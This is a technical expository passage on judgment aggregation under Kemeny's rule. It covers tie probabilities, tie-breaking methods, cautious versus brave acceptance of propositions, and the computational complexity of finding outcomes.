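We can calculate how often ties occur when votes are random. The table assumes that each person is equally likely to hold any of the three judges' sets, independently of the others.

| Number of people | Probability of more than one outcome |
|---|---|
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 7 | 19% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 101 | about 8% |
| 1,001 | about 2% |

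The probability of a tie declines unevenly at first because some numbers divide more easily into equal camps. Five people, for example, often split two, two and one. In large groups the probability falls in proportion to 1/√n. Xia (2020), in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, proves that this is also the usual rate for plurality voting, the Borda count and several other methods when votes are uniformly random, but does not cover Kemeny's rule.

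Uniformly random votes probably produce ties more often than real votes do. *Split Cycle* (2020) calls random votes a "worst case scenario" for a voting method that can return several winners. If the probabilities of the three sets are 40%, 35% and 25% instead of equal, the chance of a tie among 1,001 people drops from about 2% to about 0.3%, and it continues to fall exponentially as the group grows.

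In a small group, the chance of a tie depends heavily on whether the number of voters is odd or even. If three voters rank three options at random, they tie only when their rankings form a cycle, which happens in 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or less than 6%. Two voters tie unless they submit the same ranking, so they tie in five cases out of six.

Real data on judgments is scarce. Costantini and colleagues used hotel reviews from TripAdvisor that rated value for money, rooms, location, cleanliness, front desk and service. They counted four or five stars as a yes and anything lower as a no, which produced 1,850 profiles, one per hotel, with an average of 68 reviews each. They compared majority voting with two rules that also reward agreement on groups of issues, and observed no ties under those two rules. Majority voting, which here is the same as Kemeny's rule, needed a tie-breaking convention,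 and they resolved its ties in favour of no. They give no count of these ties, but report that resolving them in favour of yes made no significant difference to the results. Because the agenda had no constraint, ties could arise only from an even split among a hotel's reviewers, so the experiment doesn't show how often contradictory majorities lead to ties.

Better figures exist for elections, though they concern single winners. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), most of the voting rules tied in about 5% of elections, and the Borda count in 1%. Ties were at least three times as common in elections where no candidate beat every rival by a majority. This fits the theory, because such elections lack the consistent majorities that guarantee a unique result. On another collection of real elections, Xia found ties in 1.6% of cases under the Borda count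 and in 31.3% under veto, where the candidate with the fewest last-place votes wins. Veto ties so often because many of these elections had more candidates than voters, so several candidates could receive no last-place votes. Kemeny rankings can also tie in lower positions, so they may tie more often than a contest for first place.

### Breaking ties by a fixed order

When several outcomes tie, a group that needs one answer must add a method for choosing among them. Every such method violates Continuity, one of Nehring and Pivato's three axioms, because adding even a tiny share of people who hold a rejected outcome would make that outcome the only optimal one. The methods differ in which other properties they violate.

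The simplest way to break ties is to list all the judgment sets in a fixed order and return the tied outcome that comes first. This preserves Reinforcement. Suppose J comes first among the outcomes of each of two separate groups. The merged group's outcomes are the ones both groups share, so they include J, and J still comes first because every other shared outcome is after it in the list.

The drawback of a fixed order is that it favours some answers over others. An alphabetical order, for example, always gives the three voters in a Condorcet cycle a > b > c, whichever of them holds that ranking. This is hard to justify for a choice between candidates, but may be reasonable if one answer has a prior claim. In Kornhauser and Sager's contract case, the three judges' sets of judgments tie under Kemeny's rule, and only judge X's includes a verdict of liable. A court that presumes a defendant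 not liable could rank the sets with a verdict of not liable first. This would settle the verdict, but the court would still have to choose between judge Y's reason (no valid contract) and judge Z's (no breach).

A poorly chosen order can also link unrelated decisions. In an example from Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic, one person accepts two unrelated propositions, a and b, and another rejects both. The tie-breaking order ranks ¬a first when the group votes only on a, and ¬b first when it votes only on b, but ranks accepting both first when the group votes on them together. The group then rejects both propositions in separate votes and accepts both in a joint vote. To prevent this, the order must meet a further condition. If it ranks one set of answers above another on each of two independent parts, it must also rank the combination of the higher sets above the combination of the lower ones. An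 order meets this condition if it goes through the issues in a fixed sequence and, at the first issue where two sets differ, ranks the set with "no" higher.

### Leaving the choice to a chair or a lottery

A group that doesn't want to favour any answer in advance can favour a person instead, usually the chair. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (2015) observes that in most cases no method of breaking ties treats all people and all options alike, so it looks for methods that treat people alike only within certain subgroups. A simple case is a committee whose members are interchangeable except for the chair. The symmetry argument for rankings then no longer applies. Any renaming that leaves the profile unchanged and keeps the chair in place must also leave the chair's ranking unchanged, so it cannot rename any options.

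With judgments, knowing the chair's answers may not be enough to break a tie. Suppose that two members of a climate panel agree with judge 1, two agree with judge 3, and the chair agrees with judge 2. The sets of judges 1 and 3 tie at a total distance of 6, against 8 for the chair's set and 7 for (no, yes, yes). Both tied sets are at distance 2 from the chair's set, so the rule "choose the outcome closest to the chair" does not break the tie. The panel would have to ask the chair to choose between the two directly.

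Breaking a tie by lottery favours no person and no answer before the draw. Xia mentions that under Alabama law, if the two leading candidates for a county office tie, the sheriff draws lots in their presence. The law does not cover ties between three or more candidates. That gap would be serious for a group using Kemeny's rule, because a cycle among three options produces a three-way tie when its majorities are all the same size.

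The drawback of a lottery is that the result no longer depends only on the votes, so a group that votes the same way twice can reach opposite conclusions. A lottery can also violate Reinforcement. Two panels, each with one member who agrees with judge 1 and one who agrees with judge 2, might both draw judge 1's set. If the panels merge, the four members are still evenly divided and might draw judge 2's set.

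A lottery that gives every optimal outcome an equal chance can also favour one side of an even split. Phung and Hamel's four voters are divided two against two on whether option 3 should be above option 2, but only two of the eight optimal rankings put it there, so the lottery would do so 25% of the time. It would put 3 above 8 75% of the time, although the voters are evenly divided on that pair too. These probabilities depend on how many optimal rankings contain each ordering, which has little to do with the strength of support for it.

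*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) treats random tie-breaking as a fixed order, and acknowledges that a more careful analysis would assign a probability to each possible result. A group could apply the simpler version by drawing a complete order at random once and using it for all later decisions. This would preserve Reinforcement, but also any bias the draw produced.

### Adding a second criterion

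The remaining approach is to look for a reason to prefer one of the tied outcomes. In the example from Botan and colleagues with two people and six issues, Kemeny's rule returns 110000, 001100 and 010000. If the group breaks ties by choosing the outcome with the smallest sum of squared distances, the scores are 16, 16 and 10, so it adopts the compromise, 010000. This criterion also preserves Reinforcement, because an outcome's score for a merged group is the sum of its scores for the two original groups.

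Using the sum of squared distances to break ties does not guarantee a single result. For the three judges, each tied set has a sum of 0 + 4 + 4 = 8, so the tie remains. No other criterion that treats all people alike and all options alike could break the tie in the Condorcet cycle, because the symmetry argument applies to the rule and its tie-breaker together.

Another approach is to combine the tied outcomes into one. Muravyov and colleagues do this for rankings by adding up each option's positions in all the optimal rankings and ordering the options by these sums, which amounts to applying the Borda count to the optimal rankings. Options with equal sums share a place. In one of their examples, five voters rank six options, and the two optimal rankings are 4, 2, 1, 3, 6, 5 and 4, 2, 5, 1, 3, 6. The combined ranking is 4, 2, 1, then 3 and 5 together, then 6. Muravyov and Emelyanova develop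 the method further in *Kemeny rule for preference aggregation* (2021).

The combined ranking need not be optimal. Both of the original rankings in the example have the minimum total distance, 58, on a scale where reversing a voter's strict preference counts as 2. The pairwise totals published by Muravyov and colleagues give the combined ranking a total distance of 60, whichever of 3 and 5 goes first. For the Condorcet cycle, the method ties all three options, which avoids favouritism but does not rank them.

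Combining tied outcomes is even less promising for judgments, because the obvious method, a majority vote among the tied sets, can bring back the contradiction that Kemeny's rule was supposed to remove. For the three judges, the tied sets are their own, and the majority vote returns the contradictory set (yes, no, yes).

### Leaving the tie in place

Some groups do not need to break ties. Anderson, Chartier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and the set of optimal rankings for the linear ordering problem*, argue for finding some or all of the optimal rankings instead of reporting only one. The linear ordering problem is the optimisation problem behind Kemeny's rule for rankings. Anyone placed lower in the published ranking than in another optimal ranking has an interest in knowing that the other exists.

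When there are too many optimal rankings to list, a group can still find out how much they differ. *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data* (2021) gives a method for computing the largest distance between two optimal rankings. For Phung and Hamel's voters this distance is 4, out of a possible 28, so any of the eight optimal rankings gives a fair idea of the others. For two voters with opposite rankings, every possible ranking is optimal, and publishing just one would be misleading. Such a group could publish the range of outcomes, or keep only the answers that all the outcomes share.

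## Cautious and brave acceptance: what the group can be said to believe

When a group does not break a tie, the question "does the group accept q?" has no definite answer. In the three-judge example, one outcome contains q and the other two contain ¬q, and Kemeny's rule gives no reason to choose one over another.

A group bravely accepts a proposition φ if at least one outcome contains φ, and cautiously accepts φ if every outcome does. Endriss and colleagues describe these as what the group possibly accepts and what it certainly accepts, given that it will eventually adopt one of the outcomes. The eleven technicians have only one outcome, so they bravely and cautiously accept the same propositions. The three judges bravely accept every proposition and its negation, but cautiously accept none of them.

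| Proposition | Outcomes that contain it | Bravely accepted | Cautiously accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | judge 1's and judge 2's sets | yes | no |
| ¬p | judge 3's set | yes | no |
| q | judge 1's set | yes | no |
| ¬q | judge 2's and judge 3's sets | yes | no |
| p→q | judge 1's and judge 3's sets | yes | no |
| ¬(p→q) | judge 2's set | yes | no |

The panel bravely accepts all six propositions on its agenda and cautiously accepts none of them.

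### Three verdicts on each issue

A group cautiously accepts φ exactly when it does not bravely accept ¬φ, because every outcome is complete and consistent and so contains exactly one of the two. If every outcome contains φ, then by consistency none contains ¬φ. Conversely, if no outcome contains ¬φ, then by completeness every outcome contains φ. Without completeness, an outcome could leave the issue blank and contain neither.

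Lang and Slavkovik use this duality in *How Hard is it to Compute Majority-Preserving Judgment Aggregation Rules?* to justify studying only the cautious question, which they find "more natural". Endriss and colleagues study the brave one. Because of the duality, results about how hard it is to answer one question for a single proposition carry over to the other.

There is always at least one outcome, so a group bravely accepts everything it cautiously accepts. Each issue therefore gets one of three verdicts: yes in every outcome, no in every outcome, or open, meaning that the group bravely accepts both answers. In Phung and Hamel's example with four voters, the eight optimal rankings agree on 24 of the 28 pairs of options, and the other four pairs are open.

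### Combining conclusions

A group's cautious conclusions never contradict one another, because every outcome contains them all and is consistent. They are also closed under entailment within the agenda. Suppose that the cautious conclusions, together with any integrity constraint, entail another proposition ψ on the agenda. An outcome containing ¬ψ would be inconsistent, because it would also contain all the cautious conclusions. Every outcome therefore contains ψ, which makes ψ a cautious conclusion too. In Phung and Hamel's example, the 24 settled comparisons form a partial ranking, with gaps but no cycles.

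A group that publishes only the answers its outcomes share can leave out something that all the outcomes imply, because those answers cover only the issues on the agenda. All three of the climate panel's outcomes imply q→p, since two contain p and the third contains ¬q. But q→p is not on the agenda, and it does not follow from the panel's list of cautious conclusions, which is empty. If the panel added q→p as a fourth issue, all three judges would accept it, the same three views would still tie, and the panel would cautiously accept it.

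Logicians make a similar distinction for reasoning from inconsistent information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) considers the largest consistent parts of such information, those to which nothing more can be added without contradiction. A "free" consequence follows from what all these parts have in common, while an "inevitable" consequence follows from each part taken separately. The largest consistent parts of the judges' majority set, {p, ¬q, p→q}, are its three pairs. The pairs have no member in common, but each entails q→p, so q→p is an inevitable consequence but not a free one.

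Brave conclusions, unlike cautious ones, can together entail a judgment that the group does not bravely accept. The earlier five-member panel whose chair agrees with judge 2 has the outcomes (yes, yes, yes) and (no, no, yes). The panel bravely accepts p and bravely accepts ¬q, which together entail ¬(p→q). But it does not bravely accept ¬(p→q), because both outcomes contain p→q.

A group can bravely accept several mutually consistent propositions even when no outcome contains them all. The three judges' panel bravely accepts q because of judge 1's set and ¬p because of judge 3's. The only consistent set containing both is (no, yes, yes), but its total distance is 5, above the minimum of 4. This cannot happen with cautious acceptance, because the group cautiously accepts each proposition in a set if and only if every outcome contains the whole set.

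For this reason, Endriss and colleagues generalise the brave question to ask whether some outcome contains a whole set of answers. They point out that the cautious question needs no such generalisation. A panel can also use the general brave question to build an outcome one issue at a time, provided that it includes its earlier answers in each new question. Some outcome contains ¬p, so the panel can start with ¬p. No outcome contains both ¬p and q, so it must continue with ¬q, which gives judge 3's set. A panel that asked about ¬p and q separately would get two yeses and could end up with (no, yes, yes).

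### Choosing a reading

The example of the technicians' machine shows when cautious and brave acceptance are each useful. Suppose technician 4 is absent. For each component, a majority of the other ten still judges that it works, now by margins of 4, 2, 4 and 2. Kemeny's rule returns three diagnoses, each overruling majorities whose margins total 4: only component 1 is faulty, only component 3 is faulty, or only components 2 and 4 are faulty. For each component, the group bravely accepts that it is faulty, but cautiously accepts neither that it is faulty nor that it works.

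A repair crew can use the brave conclusions to decide which spare parts to bring and which components to test. These conclusions don't justify replacing all four components, because no diagnosis has more than two faulty ones. For a step that is hard to reverse, such as scrapping a component, the crew should want a cautious conclusion, which holds however the tie is broken. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes brave reasoning as useful for surveying the options before values or preferences narrow them down, and cautious reasoning as useful for finding uncontested conclusions.

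Whether the cautious or the brave reading is the careful one, in the everyday sense, depends on how the question is put. A crew that trusts a component only if it works in every outcome must suspect any component that is faulty in at least one, because the two policies are the same by duality. Someone who wants a group to be "cautious" therefore has to say which mistake it should avoid.

### Silence as a way of resolving ties

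A group can adopt its cautious conclusions as its judgment set and leave the open issues blank instead of breaking a tie. This always gives a single, consistent result without favouring any person or answer. It avoids the symmetry problem that rules out a single fair ranking for the Condorcet cycle, because renaming the options leaves the blank issues blank. The five-member climate panel would report only p→q, that the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free if concentrations exceed 650 parts per million, and would make no forecast about either concentrations or ice.

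The obvious objection to cautious acceptance is that it may leave the group with no view just when someone needs an answer. The three judges' panel would publish no judgments at all. Readers could not even tell that the rule had excluded (no, yes, yes), since publishing nothing is compatible with all four consistent sets. A court in the same position still has to rule for one side. Whether the group has a view can also depend on a single person. With a thousand copies of each judge, the panel has no view on any issue, but adding one more person who agrees with judge 2 gives it a view on every issue.

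One reply is that the group is silent only on what the votes and the rule have left unsettled. It is also silent on much less than a group that accepts only propositions with very large majorities. With all eleven technicians, a threshold of more than two thirds would guarantee consistency, but only the judgment that component 1 works, with 8 votes, would meet it, whereas Kemeny's rule gives a cautious answer on all four components. This seems a good defence for a panel that reports to others, who can wait or ask for more evidence. It doesn't help the court, which needs a tie-breaker for at least the verdict.

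Some groups avoid blanks by treating them as refusals. In *Manipulating Skeptical and Credulous Consequences when Merging Beliefs*, Haret and Wallner (2019) describe four people who must give an award to at least one of three candidates, a, b and c. Each person may submit an incomplete opinion, and its distance from a possible result is measured from the closest complete opinion consistent with what that person submitted. Two results tie for the smallest total distance, an award to b alone and an award to both a and b. If the group gives no award when in doubt, only b receives one, but if it gives an award to everyone who wins in at least one of the tied results, both a and b do. Haret and Wallner treat the two policies as ways of breaking ties.

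Such a policy answers every issue, but the answers may be inconsistent. Suppose one person wants to honour only a and another only b. Honouring only a, honouring only b and honouring both then tie. No candidate wins in all three outcomes, so a group that refuses when in doubt gives no award, which breaks its rule that somebody must get one. On the climate panel, replacing each blank with "no" gives the contradictory result (no, no, no). To be sure of avoiding such contradictions, the group must leave blank issues undecided.

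### The origin of the terms

The terms "cautious" and "brave" come from research on default reasoning, which is reasoning from rules that have exceptions. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not. In Reiter's 1980 default logic, this information has two "extensions", which are coherent sets of conclusions that a reasoner could reach by applying the rules. Nixon is a pacifist in one extension but not in the other.

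Horty's *Skepticism and floating conclusions* (2002) lists three ways to draw conclusions when there are several extensions: pick one extension arbitrarily, accept whatever is in at least one, or accept only what is in all of them. Horty reports that the distinction was implicit in Reiter's paper, that McDermott described it as one between brave and cautious reasoning, and that Touretzky and colleagues introduced the terms "credulous" and "skeptical" for it.

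The example of the three judges fits this framework closely if each majority answer is a default, so that the panel accepts each of p, p→q and ¬q unless doing so would cause a contradiction. Any two of these defaults can apply together, and each pair settles the third issue against the majority, so the three extensions correspond to the panel's three outcomes. Lang and Slavkovik use a correspondence of this kind in their proofs about the rule that returns the whole Condorcet set. Kemeny's rule in effect also weights each default by its majority margin and keeps only the extensions whose rejected defaults have the least total weight.

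Horty considers making brave conclusions consistent by reporting only that there is good reason to believe each of them. A panel could likewise announce that its votes allow p and also allow ¬p. Both statements are true, but, as Horty says of the Nixon case, they leave open which conclusion to draw.

Authors don't use the terms uniformly. Horty uses "credulous" both for picking one extension and for accepting what is in at least one, although the first policy always gives a consistent result and the second may not. Haret and Wallner note that usage varies, and count only positive decisions as accepted. In their award example, the group therefore does not "skeptically accept" that c gets nothing, even though c wins in neither result. De Haan applies "cautious" to a form of misreporting, where it refers to comparing all the outcomes before a false report with all those after it.

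### Agreement without a common reason

Horty also raises an objection to cautious acceptance. A person will receive half a million dollars if either parent leaves them money, and must decide whether to put a large deposit on a yacht. A reliable brother writes that the mother will leave this person her money but the father will not. An equally reliable sister writes the opposite. Either letter implies that the person will receive the half million, so a cautious reasoner accepts that conclusion. But each sibling contradicts the other's reason for it, and it is easy to imagine that both are wrong about the good news and the person will get nothing. Logicians call such a conclusion "floating" because every extension supports it but no single argument for it is in all of them.

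Kemeny's rule can produce floating conclusions too. Suppose that judge Y, who finds only a breach, and judge Z, who finds only a valid contract, hear the contract case without judge X. Three judgment sets tie as outcomes: Y's, Z's, and one with neither a contract nor a breach. The defendant is not liable in all three, so the court cautiously accepts that verdict. It does not cautiously accept either possible reason for the verdict, that there was no contract or that there was no breach.

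This should worry a court that wants the truth. If each premise independently has a 50% chance of being true, and each judge is right about each premise 90% of the time, with independent errors, then after hearing only from Y, the probability that the defendant is not liable is 91%. Z reaches the same verdict but disagrees with Y on both premises, so their findings cancel out. After hearing from both, each premise again has a 50% chance of being true, and the probability that the defendant is not liable falls to 75%.

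Floating conclusions can also disappear when groups merge. Suppose that in one panel of five judges, two agree with X that there was both a contract and a breach, and three agree with Z. In a second panel of five, two agree with X and three with Y. Each panel finds the defendant not liable. Among all ten judges, however, majorities of 7 to 3 for a contract and 7 to 3 for a breach conflict with a majority of 6 to 4 for not liable. Kemeny's rule overrules the smallest majority, so the merged panel finds the defendant liable. This cannot happen if the two panels have an outcome in common. By Reinforcement, the merged panel's outcomes are then the shared ones, so it keeps every cautious conclusion that either panel had.

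The best reply is that cautious acceptance guarantees only that, given these votes and this rule, no way of breaking the tie would change the answer. It does not guarantee that the answer is true. Y and Z can safely announce that the defendant is not liable, whichever reason they would have settled on. Whether anyone else should rely on a floating conclusion may depend on the stakes. Horty acknowledges that many people would risk a deposit of one dollar on the siblings' letters, but responds that logics would then have to grade conclusions by how well supported they are.

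A court that owes the parties a reason could adopt a stricter standard and announce a verdict only if it also cautiously accepts a reason for that verdict. The court would have to use legal doctrine to identify the reasons, because a judgment set is only a list of answers. Horty points out that standard default logic has the same limitation, since its extensions contain conclusions but not the arguments for them.

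### Ties and missing votes

Voting theorists ask similar questions about elections in which some preferences are unknown. In *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*, Konczak and Lang define a possible winner as a candidate who wins under at least one completion of the voters' partial rankings, and a necessary winner as one who wins under every completion. These definitions depend on how the unknown preferences could be filled in, whereas brave and cautious acceptance concern tied outcomes when the votes are known.

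A group can face both kinds of uncertainty at once. Suppose that judges 1 and 2 have voted but judge 3 has not.

| Judge 3's answers | Outcomes | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (yes, yes, yes) | (yes, yes, yes) | in every outcome | in every outcome |
| (no, yes, yes) | (yes, yes, yes) | in every outcome | in every outcome |
| (yes, no, no) | (yes, no, no) | in every outcome | in no outcome |
| (no, no, yes) | all three judges' sets | in some outcomes | in some outcomes |

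The panel is certain to accept p bravely, but it will not accept p cautiously if judge 3 answers (no, no, yes). Depending on judge 3's answers, it may accept q cautiously or not accept it at all. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders* makes the corresponding distinction for elections, splitting each of Konczak and Lang's questions by whether a candidate must be the only winner or may be one of several. Saying that the panel "might accept" q is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that judge 3's vote could still put q in every outcome, or that q belongs to only some of the tied outcomes even after every judge has voted.

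## Computing outcomes and answering cautious and brave questions

A small group can find the outcomes of Kemeny's rule by listing every consistent judgment set and adding up the distances. The climate panel had four sets to compare, and the technicians had thirteen. But each new issue can double the number of sets, so 30 issues can allow more than a billion. A committee ranking 15 options has to choose among more than a trillion rankings.

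Computing the total distance of any one set is easy even on a large agenda, but it is hard to check that no other consistent set has a smaller total. Answering both brave and cautious questions depends on this check.

### P, NP and oracles

A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its cube. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check that quickly. The standard example, SAT, asks whether some assignment of truth values makes a given logical formula true. Such an assignment is the proof, and substituting it into the formula checks it. SAT is also NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Complexity theorists generally assume that no such method exists, which is equivalent to assuming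 that P and NP differ.

The question "Is there a consistent judgment set with a total distance of at most k?" is in NP, because such a set, together with truth values that satisfy its formulas and the constraint, proves a "yes". For example, the diagnosis that only component 3 is faulty proves that the technicians can reach a total of 19. A "yes" to "Does some outcome contain φ?" is harder to prove. One must show a consistent set that contains φ and also rule out every consistent set with a smaller total, and there is no obvious short proof of the second part.

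An NP oracle is an imagined device that answers any question in NP in a single step. The class Θ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time while asking such an oracle only logarithmically many questions, so doubling the size of the input allows only a fixed number of additional questions. Endriss and colleagues prove that the brave question for Kemeny's rule is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, which means that it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it.

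### Finding the smallest total distance

A binary search shows that the brave question belongs to Θ₂ᵖ. Each query halves the range of possible values. For n people and m issues, the search works as follows.

1. Start with all the values that the smallest total distance could have, from 0 to nm.
2. Ask the oracle whether some consistent set has a total distance no greater than the middle value. If it answers yes, discard all higher values. If it answers no, discard the middle value and all lower ones.
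3. Repeat step 2 until only one value is left. This is the smallest total distance.
4. Ask whether some consistent set with exactly this total distance contains φ. The answer is also the answer to the brave question.

The eleven technicians judge four components, so their total distance can be anything from 0 to 44. The search takes six questions.

| Is there a consistent set with a total of at most … | Answer | Values still possible |
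|---|---|---|
| 22? | yes | 0 to 22 |
| 11? | no | 12 to 22 |
| 17? | no | 18 to 22 |
| 20? | yes | 18 to 20 |
| 19? | yes | 18 to 19 |
| 18? | no | 19 |

A seventh question settles any one proposition φ on the agenda. The oracle answers yes when φ is "component 3 is faulty" but no when φ is "component 2 is faulty", because the best diagnosis with component 2 faulty has a total of 20. For 1,000 people and 100 issues, the search takes at most 17 questions before the final one.

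In practice, a group can start with a narrower range. The smallest total is at least the majority set's total and at most the total of the best submitted set. For the technicians, these are 16 and 19, so two questions are enough to search the range. By the triangle inequality, the best submitted set's total is at most twice the smallest total, so a rough solution is always easy to find.

A computer can also submit all its questions before receiving any answers. For each k from 0 to 44, one question is whether some consistent set has a total of at most k, and another is whether some consistent set containing φ does. The group bravely accepts φ if both series of answers change from no to yes at the same k. For "component 2 is faulty", the first series changes at 19 and the second at 20. Θ₂ᵖ is also the class of problems a computer can solve this way, which is why some papers call it "parallel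 access to NP".

### Why cautious questions are no harder

A group cautiously accepts φ exactly when it does not bravely accept ¬φ, so we can answer the cautious question by running the same algorithm on ¬φ and reversing the answer. For example, to find out whether the technicians cautiously accept that component 2 works, we check whether some outcome declares it faulty. No outcome does, so they cautiously accept that it works.

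Reversing the answer takes no further oracle queries, so Θ₂ᵖ is "closed under complement" and also contains the cautious question. The cautious question is also complete for the class, because the same reversal would turn a fast method for it into one for the brave question.

Brave and cautious questions can belong to different complexity classes, depending on the rule. Under the rule that returns the whole Condorcet set, the brave question is whether some consistent set contains φ and no other consistent set follows all the same majorities and at least one more. Binary search doesn't help because the rule does not minimise a number. Endriss and colleagues show that this question is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems of the form "is there an x such that for all y …". The cautious question is complete for the complementary class, which theorists generally believe to be different.

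Switching to the geodesic distance to avoid double counting makes the computation harder in the worst case. Minimising the total geodesic distance is complete for Θ₃ᵖ, a class one level above Θ₂ᵖ, in which the oracle can answer Σ₂ᵖ questions. To check whether two sets are one link apart, one must rule out every consistent set between them, whereas computing the Hamming distance only requires counting disagreements.

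### Why a fast general method is unlikely

Endriss and colleagues show that the brave question is as hard as any problem in Θ₂ᵖ by starting from Max-Model, which is already known to be that hard. Given a formula and one of its variables, the problem is to decide whether that variable is true in at least one of the satisfying assignments with the most true variables.

Suppose a host wants to invite as many of Ada, Ben and Cleo as possible, but Ada refuses to come if either of the others does. Ada can't be at a largest possible party, because Ben and Cleo can come together and Ada can only come alone. With hundreds of guests and arbitrary conditions, however, deciding whether a given guest can be at a largest possible party is as hard as any problem in Θ₂ᵖ.

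The proof turns every problem of this kind into a judgment profile. In this example, the agenda has one issue for each guest ("Ada comes" and so on) and four dummy issues for each guest, making 15 in all. A judgment set is admissible if it does one of two things:

- It accepts all four dummy issues of at least one guest.
- It rejects every dummy issue and describes a party that respects the guests' conditions.

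The first of three voters rejects "Ada comes", accepts the other two guests and Ada's four dummy issues, and rejects the remaining dummies. The second and third voters do the same for Ben and Cleo. Each voter's set is admissible because it accepts four dummy issues of the same guest. The majority accepts all three guests and rejects every dummy, by two votes to one each time, but this outcome is inadmissible because Ada won't come with the others.

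The group can make the result admissible by accepting four dummy issues, which overrules four majorities, or by dropping guests, which overrules at most three. All the margins are equal, so Kemeny's rule drops as few guests as possible. Its only outcome is the party of Ben and Cleo, with a total distance of 16, compared with 19 for the best set that accepts dummy issues. The group therefore bravely accepts "Ada comes" if and only if Ada can be at a largest party.

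The same construction works for any number of guests, with one voter for each guest and enough dummy issues. A fast method for Kemeny's rule would therefore give a fast method for Max-Model and every other problem in Θ₂ᵖ. Since all the margins are equal, the proof also covers the Slater rule. Endriss and colleagues point out that the result for Kemeny's rule can also be proved from earlier work. Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel showed in 2005 that finding the winner of a Kemeny election is Θ₂ᵖ-hard, and rankings are a special case of judgments.

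### How the result developed

Endriss, Grandi and Porello published the first study of these questions, *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, in 2012. They showed that finding outcomes under Kemeny's rule is complete for parallel access to NP, whereas finding them under quota rules and premise-based voting takes polynomial time. In 2014, Lang and Slavkovik studied the cautious question for several rules that follow the majority whenever it is consistent.

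Endriss and de Haan (2015), in *Complexity of the Winner Determination Problem in Judgment Aggregation*, returned to the brave question. They considered it more natural than the cautious one because the main task is to compute an outcome. The hardness proof above is based on a new one they gave, which applies to finding an outcome as well as to answering yes-or-no questions. The 2020 paper by Endriss and colleagues brought this work together for eleven rules and six frameworks. It proves that the problem is in Θ₂ᵖ in the most general framework and as hard as anything in Θ₂ᵖ in the most restricted one, so both results hold for all six.

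### Finding and listing whole outcomes

A group usually wants a complete set of answers, not just a yes or no about φ. Separate brave answers may not fit together in one outcome, so the question has to cover a whole list of answers. Endriss and colleagues also allow other lists to be ruled out, by asking whether some outcome contains everything in one list but not the whole of any of the others.

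For the three judges, a computer can build an outcome one issue at a time, trying "yes" first on each. It gets three yeses and finds judge 1's set.

To find another outcome, the computer repeats the process with judge 1's set excluded. Some other outcome contains p, but none contains both p and q, so the computer adds ¬q. No outcome contains p, ¬q and p→q, so it adds ¬(p→q), which gives judge 2's set. With that set also excluded, the same steps lead to judge 3's. No outcomes remain once all three sets are excluded, so the computer has found them all.

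Each outcome takes at most m + 1 general questions, one to check that another outcome exists and m to find it. Listing all the outcomes can still take a very long time if there are many, such as the 59,049 in the example with ten regions.

Endriss and de Haan point out that building an outcome in this way may take more questions than necessary. A real SAT solver that finds a formula satisfiable also returns a satisfying assignment, so they consider an oracle that supplies a "witness" with every yes. For the technicians, when the oracle answers yes to whether some set has a total of at most 19, it also returns the winning diagnosis. A computer with a witness oracle can always find an outcome with only logarithmically many questions.

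Witnesses also help to separate the issues on which all outcomes agree from those that are open. Suppose technician 4 is removed, leaving ten technicians, and the computer has found the outcome in which only component 1 is faulty. A query to the oracle for an outcome in which component 1 works returns the diagnosis that only component 3 is faulty, so components 1 and 3 are both open. A second query, for an outcome in which component 2 is faulty, returns the diagnosis that components 2 and 4 are faulty, so those two are also open, and two queries have settled the status of all four issues.

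### Easy cases

The hardness result means only that no fast method is likely to work for every agenda and profile. In the earlier example with ten unrelated regions, a group can still compare four sets for each region separately, or 40 in all, instead of more than a million combinations.

The problem is also easy if the constraint is in disjunctive normal form, meaning that it lists alternatives, each requiring certain answers, and a judgment set is admissible if it satisfies at least one of them. For each alternative, the group adopts the required answers, follows the majority on everything else, and adds up the margins it has overruled. The smallest sum gives the outcome. The technicians' constraint has three alternatives, with sums of 5, 3 and 4. To check whether some outcome declares component 2 faulty, the group adds that answer to each alternative, which changes the sums to 8, 6 and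 4. The smallest is now above 3, so no outcome declares component 2 faulty.

Any constraint can be rewritten in this form, but the list of alternatives may become very long. For rankings of ten options, an alternative can leave at most five of the 45 pairs open, because two open pairs with an option in common would allow a cycle. Each alternative therefore covers at most 2⁵ = 32 rankings, so the list must contain at least 113,400 alternatives. Endriss and colleagues mention later work by de Haan, who looked for other convenient forms using methods from knowledge compilation, which translates a formula in advance so that later questions are easy to answer.

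Outcomes are easy to compute for some profiles whatever the constraint, including "unidimensionally aligned" ones, in which the people can stand in a row that separates yes from no on every issue. If n is odd, the person in the middle agrees with the majority on every issue, so that person's judgment set is the only outcome. If n is even, the group bravely accepts a proposition when at least one of the two people in the middle accepts it, and cautiously accepts it when both do. To find such a row, one can try each person in turn at one end and line up the others by their Hamming distance from that person.

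### Which quantities need to be small

A problem may also be easy because some part of it is small. De Haan's *Parameterized Complexity Results for the Kemeny Rule in Judgment Aggregation* considers five such quantities: the number of issues, the length of the formulas on the agenda, the length of the constraint, the number of people, and the largest Hamming distance between any two people's judgments. The results depend on whether the issues are plain yes/no variables linked by a constraint or can be compound formulas.

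| What is small | Issues are plain variables | Issues can be formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Number of issues | fast | fast with a few oracle questions |
| Length of the constraint | fast | hard |
| Number of people | hard | hard |
| Largest distance between people | polynomial for any fixed distance | hard |
| Number of people and largest distance | polynomial for any fixed distance | fast with a few oracle questions |
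| Number of issues, length of the constraint and length of formulas | fast | fast |

"Fast" means that the running time may increase steeply with the small quantity but grows only as a fixed power of the input size. "Hard" means that the problem is still as hard as any problem in Θ₂ᵖ when the quantity is fixed at some small number.

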